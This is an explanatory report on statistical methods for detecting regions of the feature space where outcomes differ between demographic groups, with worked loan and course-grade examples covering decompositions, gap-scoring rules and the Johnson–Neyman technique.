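# Finding where outcomes are generated differently across demographic groups

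## What does it mean for outcomes to be generated differently in two groups?

Statistical models of people usually start from a short list of recorded characteristics. A lender, for example, records an applicant's income and length of employment, and a clinic records a patient's age and weight. Two people with identical records can still have different chances of repaying a loan or falling ill, and sometimes those chances differ systematically between demographic groups, such as women and men or Asian and White patients. The difference may exist only among people with one combination of characteristics. Economists encountered this problem when studying wage gaps, medical statisticians when predicting risk, and machine-learning researchers when studying fairness and models that fail in a new population.

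People with the same estimated risk of diabetes can have the disease at different rates depending on their race. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, estimated risk from age and body mass index alone, using data on about 18,000 adults from a US national health survey. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes overall, but about 2% of the Asian patients did. Among White patients with an estimated risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had diabetes. The mismatch between estimated and actual rates persisted when the researchers added more characteristics to the model, including family history, income and insurance status.

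### Terms

The *features*, X, are the recorded characteristics an analyst uses to compare people. The *group attribute*, A, is the demographic label that divides the population, such as race, gender or age band, and is not included in X. The *outcome*, Y, is a recorded event or quantity, such as a loan repayment, an illness or a wage. A model's forecast of repayment is a prediction, not an outcome.

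Each group has its own *outcome function*, which maps features to the distribution of the outcome among that group's members. Most work summarises this distribution by its mean, E[Y | X=x, A=a], the average outcome among members of group a whose features equal x. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the mean is a probability. Outcomes are generated differently in two groups when the groups' outcome functions differ at some x. The *conditional gap* at x is one group's mean minus the other's. *The Sorted Effects Method* (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo, 2015) calls this difference a "predictive effect", since it has no causal meaning without further assumptions.

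A conditional gap depends on which features X includes. If women and men with the same schooling earn different wages, adding occupation to X may shrink the gap or remove it. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) write that outcomes can differ between populations with the same features because of unrecorded factors, among other reasons. One remedy they suggest is to look for additional features that make the relationship between features and outcomes stable. They built their method to explain why a model performs worse in one population than in another, such as a model trained on employment records from West Virginia and used in Maryland. Applying the method to two demographic groups is an adaptation that compares the outcomes themselves instead of a model's losses.

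A *region* is a subset of the feature space, often written as a rule. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) represents a region as a function that equals 1 for people inside it and 0 for people outside, and gives the example of ages 36 to 63 combined with certain ranges of cholesterol and maximum heart rate. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that cut points can be unstable and that people on either side of one may be much alike, so a region describes variation but does not prove that the population is divided into distinct types.

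Finally, the comparison needs *overlap*, meaning that both groups must occur at the feature values in question. Xu and Vreeken require that, at every x that occurs, the probability of belonging to each group lies strictly between 0 and 1. Where only one group occurs, the other group's mean does not exist, so there is no conditional gap to estimate. Cai and colleagues therefore compare outcomes given features only over a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to feature values common in both populations.

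### A loan example

For example, a lender might have 1,000 borrowers in group A and 1,000 in group B, and record two features for each borrower, income and job tenure, each with two levels. (In formulas, A alone stands for the attribute, and the group is always written "group A".) The repayment rates below are the true probabilities, free of sampling noise.

| Income / tenure | Group A: people | Group B: people | Group A: repayment | Group B: repayment | Conditional gap |
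|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / short | 100 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Low / long | 200 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| High / short | 300 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| High / long | 400 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.66 | |

The groups differ in two ways. First, group A has more people in the cells where everyone repays well. It has 400 people with high income and long tenure, while group B has 100. This is *covariate shift*, a difference in how common each combination of features is. Second, in one cell, high income with short tenure, people with identical records repay at different rates in the two groups. This is *outcome shift*, a difference in the outcome function. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calls it concept shift, and other authors call it "Y|X shift".

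Either difference can occur without the other. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, describes four cases: the groups match in both respects, differ only in their features, differ only in disease risk given those features, or differ in both. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues use the two names only when one difference is present without the other, and call the mixture "complex shift". This report uses each name for its difference even when the other is also present, so the loan data contain both.

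### Splitting the raw gap

The *raw gap* in a region is the difference between two groups' mean outcomes there, with no adjustment for differences in their features. Over all borrowers, it is 0.80 − 0.66 = 0.14. How much of this gap comes from differences in the features, and how much from differences in the outcome function?

If group B's members kept their own incomes and tenures but repaid at group A's rates, their overall rate would be 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.70. Since their features stayed fixed, the increase from 0.66 to 0.70 comes from the outcome function alone. It accounts for 0.04 of the 0.14 gap, and the difference in features accounts for the remaining 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.80.

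In general, let f(x) and g(x) be the outcome functions of group A and group B. Then, summing over the feature values x:

raw gap = Σ P(x | group B) · [f(x) − g(x)] + Σ [P(x | group A) − P(x | group B)] · f(x)

The first sum is the average conditional gap, weighted by group B's feature distribution. Only one cell in the loan data contributes to it, adding 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

This is the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s to study wage differences between groups. They usually call the part due to features "explained" and the part due to the outcome function "unexplained" (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010, *Decomposition Methods in Economics*). These names overstate what the method shows. Fortin and colleagues warn that it divides up a gap arithmetically without necessarily revealing the mechanism behind it.

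The split also depends on whose features supply the weights. If group A's members had group B's repayment rate in each cell, their overall rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.74. The outcome function would then account for 0.06 of the raw gap and the features for 0.08. The conditional gap is still 0.20, but 30% of group A is in that cell, compared with 20% of group B. Fortin and colleagues also describe a three-part version, which for these borrowers gives 0.08 for features, 0.04 for the outcome function and 0.02 for the interaction between them. The interaction is the difference between the groups' shares in the cell, 10 percentage points, times the 0.20 gap there. No fact about the borrowers makes one version correct. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) make the same general point about the order of the swaps in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes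 Between Populations*.

Quintero and colleagues found a worse problem at the next level of detail, when an analyst divides the outcome-function part among individual features. The classical method does this with linear regressions. Replacing these with flexible models sounds like a natural improvement, but two common ways of breaking up a flexible model can then report differences in the outcome function where none exist. In the paper's simplest case the outcome equals x₁ + x₂ in both populations, and only the average of x₁ differs, by an amount μ. One of the methods, functional ANOVA, centres each feature's contribution on its own population's mean, and so it attributes −μ to a change in how x₁ relates to the outcome. (An equal and opposite amount turns up in the constant term, so the total for the outcome function is still zero.)

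One motivating case compares death rates at two hospitals, where the lower rate may reflect healthier patients or better care. The same algebra applies to demographic groups, but the interpretation differs. A hospital treats its patients, so if patients with the same features have different outcomes at the two hospitals, the difference may reflect the hospitals' performance. Demographic groups don't treat their members, so a difference between them must be explained some other way.

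Raw gaps can mislead within a region just as they can overall. Among the low-income borrowers, group A repays at 0.667 and group B at 0.643, although neither low-income cell has a conditional gap. The rates differ because group A's low-income members have longer tenure on average. Xu and Vreeken guard against this in their search by penalizing regions where the outcome still depends on the features.

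### What an average can hide

The figure of 0.04 is correct but not very informative, because it would be the same if group B repaid at a rate 0.04 lower in every cell. In the loan data, the gap is 0.20 for a fifth of group B, and there is no gap for the rest.

Gaps of opposite sign can cancel completely. If group B repaid at 0.70 instead of 0.60 in the low-income, short-tenure cell of the table, the conditional gap there would be −0.10. Since 40% of group B is in that cell, it would contribute −0.04 to the average, cancelling the +0.04 from the high-income, short-tenure cell. An analyst who looked only at the decomposition would attribute the whole raw gap, now 0.10, to features, even though 600 of the 1,000 people in group B have a different repayment probability from people in group A with the same record. The cancellation also depends on the weights, since the average gap would be 0.05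 if it were weighted by group A's features instead of group B's.

Using US data from 2015, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much women's pay differed from that of men with the same worker characteristics. Women earned about 20% less than comparable men on average, but the gap ranged from around 40% less for some women to 6.5% more for others. When the researchers also let the gap vary with unobserved characteristics, it ranged from 60% less to no difference for married women, and from 40% less to 20% more for women who had never married.

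In the heart-disease data that Xu and Vreeken analyse, men have a much higher overall rate of disease than women. The difference widens at ages 45 to 55 and narrows at 56 to 62. Among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate, the two sexes have similarly high rates.

The overall gap between two groups can run in the opposite direction from the gap within a subgroup. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2026) reports deaths among intensive-care patients in a large US database. Overall, 9.77% of patients recorded as Caucasian and 9.39% of those recorded as Asian died in hospital. Among patients admitted for cardiac arrest, the figures were 21.29% and 40.74%. These figures are unadjusted, and the last one represents 11 deaths among 27 people; with five fewer deaths it would have been 22%. The example illustrates how an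 average could hide a large difference within a subgroup, but it is weaker evidence that such a difference exists.

### Outcomes, predictions and decisions

A *pooled model* is one model of the outcome fitted to all groups together, without the group attribute. With unlimited data and complete flexibility, it predicts the average outcome among everyone who shares the same features:

E[Y | X=x] = Σ P(A=a | X=x) · E[Y | X=x, A=a], summing over the groups a

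In the high-income, short-tenure cell, group A supplies 300 of the 500 borrowers, so the prediction is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72. That is 0.08 too low for group A and 0.12 too high for group B. No one in the cell has a repayment probability of 0.72, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this aggregation bias and says the resulting model may not be the best one for any group, or may fit the dominant group. If group A made up 95% of the cell, the prediction would be 0.79, nearly right for group A and 0.19 too high for group B.

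The pooled model's failure indicates outcome shift, because under covariate shift alone the best pooled model is also the best model for each group. Pfohl and colleagues tested for this in US census data by adding race and ethnicity to the predictors. This improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, but made little difference to predictions of who earns more than $50,000. The test can miss outcome shift where the groups overlap poorly. If almost everyone with certain features belongs to one group, the pooled prediction for those features is already close to that group's mean outcome, so adding the group label changes little, however different the other group's outcome function is.

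Average outcomes can differ between groups without outcome shift. If group B repaid at a rate of 0.80 in the high-income, short-tenure cell, as group A does, the raw gap would still be 0.10.

A model can also err more for one group when there is no outcome shift. Suppose, with that change still in place, that the lender has a perfect model, which gives every borrower's true repayment probability p. Its expected squared error for a borrower is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.60 and 0.09 at p = 0.90. The average error is 0.15 for group A and 0.20 for group B. Group B's error is higher because it has a larger share of people whose repayment is hard to predict, and a modeller could not fix this with these features. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues more generally that differences in error rates reveal more about the groups' distributions of risk than about the quality of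 decisions. Equal errors also don't rule out an outcome shift. If people with the same record repay with probability 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, a model that uses group membership is equally accurate for both, even though the conditional gap is 0.6.

A lender makes decisions by applying a threshold to its predictions. Suppose it approves new applicants, distributed like the original borrowers in the table, whenever the pooled model predicts a repayment probability of at least 0.65. It approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines two criteria that apply here. Demographic parity requires a model's output to be independent of the group attribute, and these approvals violate it. Conditional demographic parity requires independence only among people who match on chosen features, and these approvals satisfy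 it because the lender treats the two groups alike in every cell. But in one of those cells, the groups repay at different rates. A lender with a separate, accurate model for each group would approve group A and refuse group B in that cell, violating conditional demographic parity because its decisions reflect the difference in outcomes.

With a threshold of 0.50, both lenders would approve everybody, so the difference in their predictions would affect no one. Something similar seems to be common in medicine. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) averaged race out of clinical risk models that use it, weighting each group's risk by its share of people with the same other risk factors, as in the formula above. If the original models were accurate, the averaged ones were substantially wrong for some groups. But the recommendation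 on whether to screen or treat stayed the same for 98% of people for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer, because few people had a risk close to the threshold.

Sometimes the recorded outcome is itself a decision. *SortedEffects* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) analyses mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990, with denial as Y and the applicants' finances and credit histories among the features. The estimated gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants with the same features averaged 5.1 percentage points and ranged from about 0 to 14. Some of that range comes from using logistic regression, in which even a single coefficient for race produces gaps of different sizes at different baseline risks. The gap describes how lenders decided, and we cannot tell from a record of denials whether Black and White borrowers with the same features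 would have repaid at different rates.

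## How is the difference within a region scored?

To rank regions, an analyst needs a score for each one. Researchers use several scores, and different scores can rank different regions first on the same data. The high-income, short-tenure cell of the loan table serves as an example. It has 300 borrowers from group A, who repay with probability 0.80, and 200 from group B, who repay with probability 0.60.

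### Five scores for one cell

The simplest score is the *difference in means*, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. For every 100 borrowers from each group in the cell, 20 more default in group B than in group A. Because everyone in the cell has the same features, this difference is also the conditional gap.

The *odds ratio* is one group's odds divided by the other's, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Group A's odds of repaying are 0.80/0.20 = 4 and group B's are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5 = 2.67. A value of 1 means no difference. Medical researchers use both measures to compare treated and untreated patients, and *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) reviews their properties. The arithmetic is the same for two demographic groups, but the result then describes a difference between the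 groups, not the effect of a treatment.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the whole distribution of the outcome in each group. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log[Q(y)/M(y)]

In the cell, M has a repayment probability of 0.70, and the divergence is ½ × 0.0257 + ½ × 0.0226 = 0.024 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match and can't exceed log 2, about 0.693. Xu and Vreeken use this score. For a yes-or-no outcome, it depends only on the two repayment rates. For an outcome such as a wage, it can be above 0 even when two groups have the same average, for example because one has far more very low and very high earners.

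Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, use the covariance between outcome and group among people with the same features. Let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let p be group A's share of the people at x. Then

Cov(Y, G | X=x) = p(1 − p) × (conditional gap at x)

The *expected conditional covariance* is the average of this covariance over the people in the region. In the cell it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.048. An analyst can also get it from a pooled model, without modelling each group separately. The pooled prediction of 0.72 is 0.08 too low for group A, and multiplying that error by group A's share of the cell gives 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048.

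Lim and colleagues built the score to find types of cases on which many decision-makers disagree. One of their datasets has more than 400 doctors who average fewer than nine patients each, so their algorithm has to sort the doctors into two groups as well as find the region. When the score is adapted to compare two demographic groups, the groups are already known and only the region has to be found. The adapted score can no longer be interpreted causally, because that interpretation assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both who handles a case and what they decide.

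The last score starts from a tolerance τ, the largest gap that an analyst is willing to disregard. With f and g as the outcome functions of groups A and B, the *expected exceedance* of a region is

Σ P(x | group B) · [f(x) − g(x) − τ], summing over the x in the region

With a tolerance of 0.05, the cell scores 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.03, where the first 0.20 is the cell's share of group B. The whole population scores 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so its average gap is within the tolerance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, defined exceedance for a model's loss in two settings, such as two hospitals, and built a statistical test on it. The score here adapts theirs by replacing the loss with the outcome. A higher loss is always worse, but either group may have the lower repayment rate, so an analyst has to compute the score in both directions.

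The table gives all five scores for the cell, for the same cell with repayment rates of 0.98 and 0.95, and for everyone with long tenure.

| Score | High income, short tenure | Same cell at 0.98 and 0.95 | Long tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.083 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.024 | 0.0034 | 0.0053 |
| Expected conditional covariance | 0.048 | 0.0072 | 0 |
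| Expected exceedance over 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.004 | −0.02 |

### The choice of scale

If the cell's repayment rates were 0.98 and 0.95, the odds would be 49 and 19. The odds ratio would be 2.58, close to the 2.67 at 0.80 and 0.60, but group B would have 3 more defaults per 100 borrowers than group A, instead of 20. Both of these measures are larger at 0.80 and 0.60, but the ratio of default rates is larger at 0.98 and 0.95. Group B defaults 2.5 times as often as group A at those rates, and twice as often at 0.80 and 0.60.

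The same thing happens in real data. Colnet and colleagues recompute the results of trials of blood-pressure drugs, in which the drugs multiplied the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6 for both mild-risk and moderate-risk patients. Without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 mild-risk patients and about 200 in 1,000 moderate-risk patients had a stroke, so the drugs prevented 6 strokes per 1,000 patients in the first group and 80 in the second. An analyst looking for a region with an unusually large effect would find one on the difference scale but not on the ratio scale.

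A gap can also be constant as a difference but vary as a ratio. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if a treatment and a characteristic such as age both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect must vary with that characteristic as a difference, a ratio or both. By the same arithmetic, if two groups differ and the outcome also varies with the features, the gap between the groups can't be constant as both a difference and a ratio.

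So whether the gap is larger in one region than in another depends on the scale. The scale doesn't affect whether there is any gap at given feature values, because when two repayment probabilities are equal, their difference is 0, their odds ratio is 1 and the divergence between them is 0.

Some researchers prefer whichever scale makes an effect look most uniform, because a uniform effect should carry over more easily to new populations. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) disputes the common belief that odds ratios are naturally more uniform than differences, and argues that statistical properties shouldn't decide the choice of scale. For a lender, how the score will be used seems a better guide, because losses depend on the number of defaults, which the difference in means measures directly.

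The odds ratio has another drawback when regions contain more than one cell. Even without covariate shift, the odds ratio of a combined group can lie outside the range of the odds ratios of its parts. In a hypothetical trial that Colnet and colleagues describe, the treated and untreated patients include the same numbers of women and men. The odds ratio is about 0.17 for both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. An analyst who merged two regions with equal odds ratios could therefore think that the gap had shrunk. Differences in means don't have this problem. In the same trial, treatment changes the probability of the outcome by 0.40 for women and 0.029 for men. One in eleven patients is a woman, and the change for everyone is the weighted average, 0.063.

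### Severity and size

The most extreme gaps tend to occur in the smallest regions. If a region contains one borrower from each group, and one repaid while the other defaulted, the observed gap is 1. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives a similar example about sorting people into clusters, in which a subgroup of one person produces a large worst-case gap however good the clustering is. To correct for this, the paper multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population.

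The weight a score gives to a region's size can change which region ranks first. Suppose one region holds 2% of people and has a gap of 0.40, and another holds 30% and has a gap of 0.10. Multiplying gap by share gives 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 for the small region and 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 for the large one, so the large region ranks first. If the analyst squares the gaps before multiplying, the small region scores slightly higher, with 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032 against 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0030.

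Both rules are cases of one formula from *subgroup discovery*, the branch of data mining that looks for unusual subsets of a population. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains that a subset's score is commonly its number of members, raised to a power between 0 and 1, times its deviation from the whole dataset. The most widely used version has a power of 1. Squaring the gaps produces the same ranking as a power of ½, because the square root of share × gap² is √share × gap. The order of the two regions above changes at a power of about 0.51. To use the formula for demographic groups, an analyst has to replace the deviation from the whole dataset with the gap between the groups inside the region, which can be very different. In wage data, Xu and Vreeken found that people aged 45 to 70 with 12 to 14 years of education had much the same wage distribution as everyone else, but men's and women's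 wages within that region differed considerably.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use the unsquared product to audit a classifier's decisions. They multiply a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and call the classifier fair if no subgroup's product exceeds a limit. They accept that this leaves small subgroups unprotected, because no one can estimate rates reliably for very small ones. If an analyst applied the rule to gaps in outcomes with a limit of 0.01, the region with 2% of people would pass despite its gap of 0.40, and no region with under 1% of people could fail.

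Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, divide a population into regions with different treatment effects. They square each region's estimated effect before averaging, and a division scores higher when that average is larger. Squaring inflates the score in small samples, because chance gaps in either direction become positive. If a region has 20 borrowers from each group and every borrower repays with probability 0.70, the true gap is 0, but the average squared estimate is 0.021, as if there were a gap of 0.145. Athey and Imbens therefore subtract a penalty for the noise in small regions.

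A higher tolerance also gives severity more weight relative to size. With τ = 0.05, the expected exceedance is 0.007 for the region with 2% of people and 0.015 for the region with 30%. With τ = 0.08, the scores are 0.0064 and 0.0060, so the smaller region ranks higher, because most of the larger region's gap now falls within the tolerance.

Xu and Vreeken use a weight designed for two populations, which they call *generality*:

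(√(share of group A in the region × share of group B in the region))^γ

The geometric mean is zero if either group is absent and small if either is rare. For the high-income, short-tenure cell, it is √(0.30 × 0.20) = 0.245. With γ = 0.2, the cell's weight is 0.75 and its divergence is 0.024, so its score is 0.75 × 0.024 = 0.018. The whole population has a weight of 1 for any γ, so its score equals its divergence, 0.0125, and the cell ranks higher. With γ = 1, the cell's score is 0.006 and the whole population ranks higher. In Xu and Vreeken's simulations, values of γ between 0.1 and 0.3 worked well, while much larger values, or no weight, worked worse.

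*Bias scan*, the method of *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), compares people's outcomes with a model's predictions. It finds the single factor that, when multiplied by the predicted odds, best fits the outcomes in a region, and scores the region by the resulting gain in log-likelihood. To compare two groups, the predictions can come from group A's outcome function and the outcomes from group B. The 200 group B borrowers in the cell then score 20.9. The score has no explicit weight for size, but twice as many borrowers with the same repayment rate would score twice as much, so a high score can reflect a wide gap or a large region. If the repayment rates were 0.98 for group A and 0.95 for group B, the 200 borrowers would score only 3.3, although the odds would change by nearly the same factor.

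Multiplying the difference by the region's size doesn't remove noise, because an overestimate for a large region also gets a large weight. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, simulated a subset containing 8% of the population, which truly deviated from the rest, and a larger one containing 15%, which didn't. When the smaller subset had 30 observations, a size-weighted score ranked the larger one first more than 20% of the time.

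Instead of using a weight, the analyst can set a minimum size, requiring each region to contain at least 5% of each group, for example, and then look for the widest gap among the regions that qualify. Lim and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both set minimum sizes. The analyst has to choose the minimum on some basis other than the score. Lim and colleagues point out that smaller minimums tend to give higher scores, so choosing the minimum with the highest score would usually lead to a tiny region.

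Yang and colleagues recommend finding the most deviant subset at every minimum size, so that a user can see the whole trade-off between size and deviance. On 19 benchmark datasets, methods with one built-in trade-off often returned no subset large enough for a user who wanted a larger one. One of them, RSD, returned none on most datasets when the minimum was 150 observations.

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, study a version of this for treatment effects. They consider the worst average effect in any subpopulation with at least a share α of the people, which is the average over the worst-affected share α. In the loan data, with conditional gaps in place of treatment effects, the average gap is 0.20 for the worst-affected 20% of group B, 0.10 for the worst-affected 40%, and 0.04 for all of it. They suggest reporting the share at which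 the average crosses some threshold of interest, which here is 80% for a threshold of 0.05. Some of these subpopulations can't be described by a simple rule. For example, the worst-affected 40% consists of the high-income, short-tenure cell and any other 20% of group B, since the gap is zero everywhere else.

### A false gap among borrowers with long tenure

In the loan data, neither long-tenure cell has a conditional gap, but among all long-tenure borrowers, group A repays at 500/600 = 0.833 and group B at 300/400 = 0.75. This raw gap of 0.083 is entirely covariate shift, because two-thirds of group A's long-tenure borrowers have high incomes, compared with a quarter of group B's.

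Any score that uses only the two overall rates in a region will show this false gap, as the difference in means, the odds ratio and the Jensen–Shannon divergence do in the table. These scores don't have this problem within a single cell, where everyone has the same features, but most regions of practical interest contain many cells.

The expected conditional covariance is zero for long tenure because it compares people with the same features before averaging. Expected exceedance is protected against false differences for the same reason, and so is bias scan when its predictions come from an accurate outcome function for group A. This protection depends on how accurate the outcome model is. A pooled model that left out income would predict 0.80 for everyone with long tenure, and the expected conditional covariance would be 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.80) = 0.02 instead of zero. Lim and colleagues warn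 that an outcome model too simple to capture the effect of the features can lead to false discoveries.

Xu and Vreeken keep the raw comparison but subtract a penalty for dependence on the features. The penalty measures, separately for each group, how far the outcome distribution at each x is from the average distribution in the region. It is zero when the region is a single cell. In the long-tenure region it is 0.053 before weighting, ten times the region's divergence, so even a weight of 0.1 makes the total score negative. They prove that where the penalty is zero, differences in features can't explain the gap. But the penalty also lowers the scores of some regions with real gaps. Suppose group B repaid at a rate 0.20 lower than group A at every income, and repayment rose with income in both groups. A region with a wide range of incomes would get a large penalty even though the conditional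 gap was the same throughout.

Another option is to split the raw gap within the region, as Singh and colleagues do for changes in a model's loss. Among high-income borrowers, for example, the repayment rate is 0.857 for group A and 0.70 for group B. When the split is weighted by group B's features, 0.133 of the 0.157 gap comes from the outcome function and 0.024 from the features. Among borrowers with long tenure, under the same split, the whole 0.083 gap comes from the features.

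### Gaps that change sign

When a score averages conditional gaps, positive and negative gaps can still cancel. In the earlier example of cancellation, group B repays at 0.70 in the low-income, short-tenure cell, where the gap is −0.10. The region "short tenure" contains 400 group B borrowers from that cell and 200 from the cell with the 0.20 gap, so the average gap weighted by group B's features is zero. Expected exceedance over 0.05 is −0.03. Bias scan's score is also zero, because group A's outcome function predicts 400 repayments among these 600 borrowers and 400 of them repay.

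The expected conditional covariance only partly cancels, because it uses different weights. The covariance is −0.016 in the low-income cell and 0.048 in the high-income cell, and each cell has 500 borrowers, so the average is 0.016. The average would have been zero if the gap in the low-income cell were −0.30. The raw difference, the odds ratio and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can also miss such differences, because two groups can have equal overall rates in a region while differing in every cell. A search over many regions may avoid the problem by separating the two cells. Cancellation is a greater risk when an analyst chooses the region in advance or allows only broad rules.

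Squared or absolute gaps can't cancel when averaged. *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) prevents cancellation in the covariance by multiplying it at each x by its own sign, +1 or −1, before averaging. For "short tenure", this gives ½ × 0.016 + ½ × 0.048 = 0.032. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the sign-weighted average is zero only if the outcome is independent of the group at all feature values where both groups occur, so in principle it can reveal any outcome shift there.

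In practice the signs are unknown. Estimating them from the same data used to compute the covariance would turn chance gaps in both directions into positive numbers, as squaring does. Scheidegger and colleagues therefore estimate the signs on one part of the data and compute the score on the rest. Their method detects dependence that the unweighted average misses, but it is typically less sensitive where that average works well.

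## How are regions found with linear regression?

The Johnson–Neyman technique is one way to find regions, and it uses only a linear regression. Palmer Johnson and the statistician Jerzy Neyman published it in 1936 for educational comparisons. The more familiar analysis of covariance also compares two groups while adjusting for a feature, but it fits parallel lines, so the estimated gap between the groups is the same at every value of the feature. *ANCOVA for nonparallel slopes* (Kowalski, Schneiderman and Willis, 1994) describes the Johnson–Neyman technique as a generalisation of this method that lets the lines have different slopes.

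Assuming that two groups have parallel regression lines can hide differences between them. Teresa Johnson (2016), in *Violation of the homogeneity of regression slopes assumption in ANCOVA*, makes up results for 40 students under two teaching treatments. Final scores rise steeply with earlier scores under one treatment and barely rise under the other, so the two lines cross. Analysis of covariance, which assumes parallel lines, finds no significant difference between the treatments, and neither does a comparison of the average final scores.

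When an analyst adapts the technique to compare two demographic groups instead of two treatments, it estimates a conditional gap.

### From two lines to a region

Let G again be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and let x be one feature. The regression is

E[Y | x, G] = β₀ + β₁G + β₂x + β₃Gx

Group B's line has intercept β₀ and slope β₂. Group A's has intercept β₀ + β₁ and slope β₂ + β₃. Subtracting one line from the other gives the conditional gap:

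gap(x) = β₁ + β₃x

So β₁ is the gap at x = 0, and β₃ is the change in the gap for each extra unit of x. The estimated gap has variance

Var(β₁) + 2x · Cov(β₁, β₃) + x² · Var(β₃)

*A Primer on Interaction Effects in Multiple Linear Regression* (Preacher, 2010) explains that the technique sets the test statistic to its critical value and solves for x, instead of testing the gap at a few chosen values of x. In a large sample, the gap differs significantly from zero at the 5% level when the square of the estimated gap is more than 3.84 (1.96²) times the estimate's variance. Both sides of that condition are quadratic in x, so the boundaries of the regions are the roots of a quadratic equation.

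Suppose a college compares the course grades of two groups, and x is a placement test scored from 0 to 10. The estimated gap is −0.30 + 0.10x grade points, the coefficients have variances 0.01 and 0.0004, and their covariance is −0.0016. The boundaries satisfy

(−0.30 + 0.10x)² = 3.84 × (0.01 − 0.0032x + 0.0004x²)

which simplifies to 0.00846x² − 0.0477x + 0.0516 = 0. The roots are about 1.46 and 4.18. Below 1.46, group A gets significantly lower grades than group B, and above 4.18 it gets significantly higher ones. Between the two boundaries, the gap is not significant.

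| Test score x | Estimated gap | 95% interval, one x at a time | 95% interval, all x at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.50 to −0.10 | −0.54 to −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 | −0.41 to 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.24 to 0.04 | −0.28 to 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.12 to 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.22 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.35 |

### Potthoff's correction

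Each interval in the third column has a 95% chance of covering the true gap at its own x. A region includes many values of x, so the chance that at least one interval misses is greater than 5%. If the two groups had identical lines, the gap would still look significant somewhere about 15% of the time over an unlimited range of x, and somewhat less often over a limited one. Testing many separate regions further increases the chance of a false positive.

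Potthoff (1964), in *On the Johnson-Neyman technique and some extensions thereof*, proposed a stricter region, for which we can be at least 95% confident that the groups differ at all of its points simultaneously. Only the critical value in the calculation changes. The estimated gap depends on two estimated coefficients, so the maximum over all x of its squared error divided by its variance follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This maximum exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so 5.99 replaces 3.84. In small samples, the critical value is instead twice that of an F distribution, which for Teresa Johnson's 40 students is 2 × 3.26 = 6.52.

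Using 5.99 widens the undecided interval in the grades example to about 0.88 to 4.49. Students who scored 1 on the placement test are in the significant region by the original method but not by Potthoff's.

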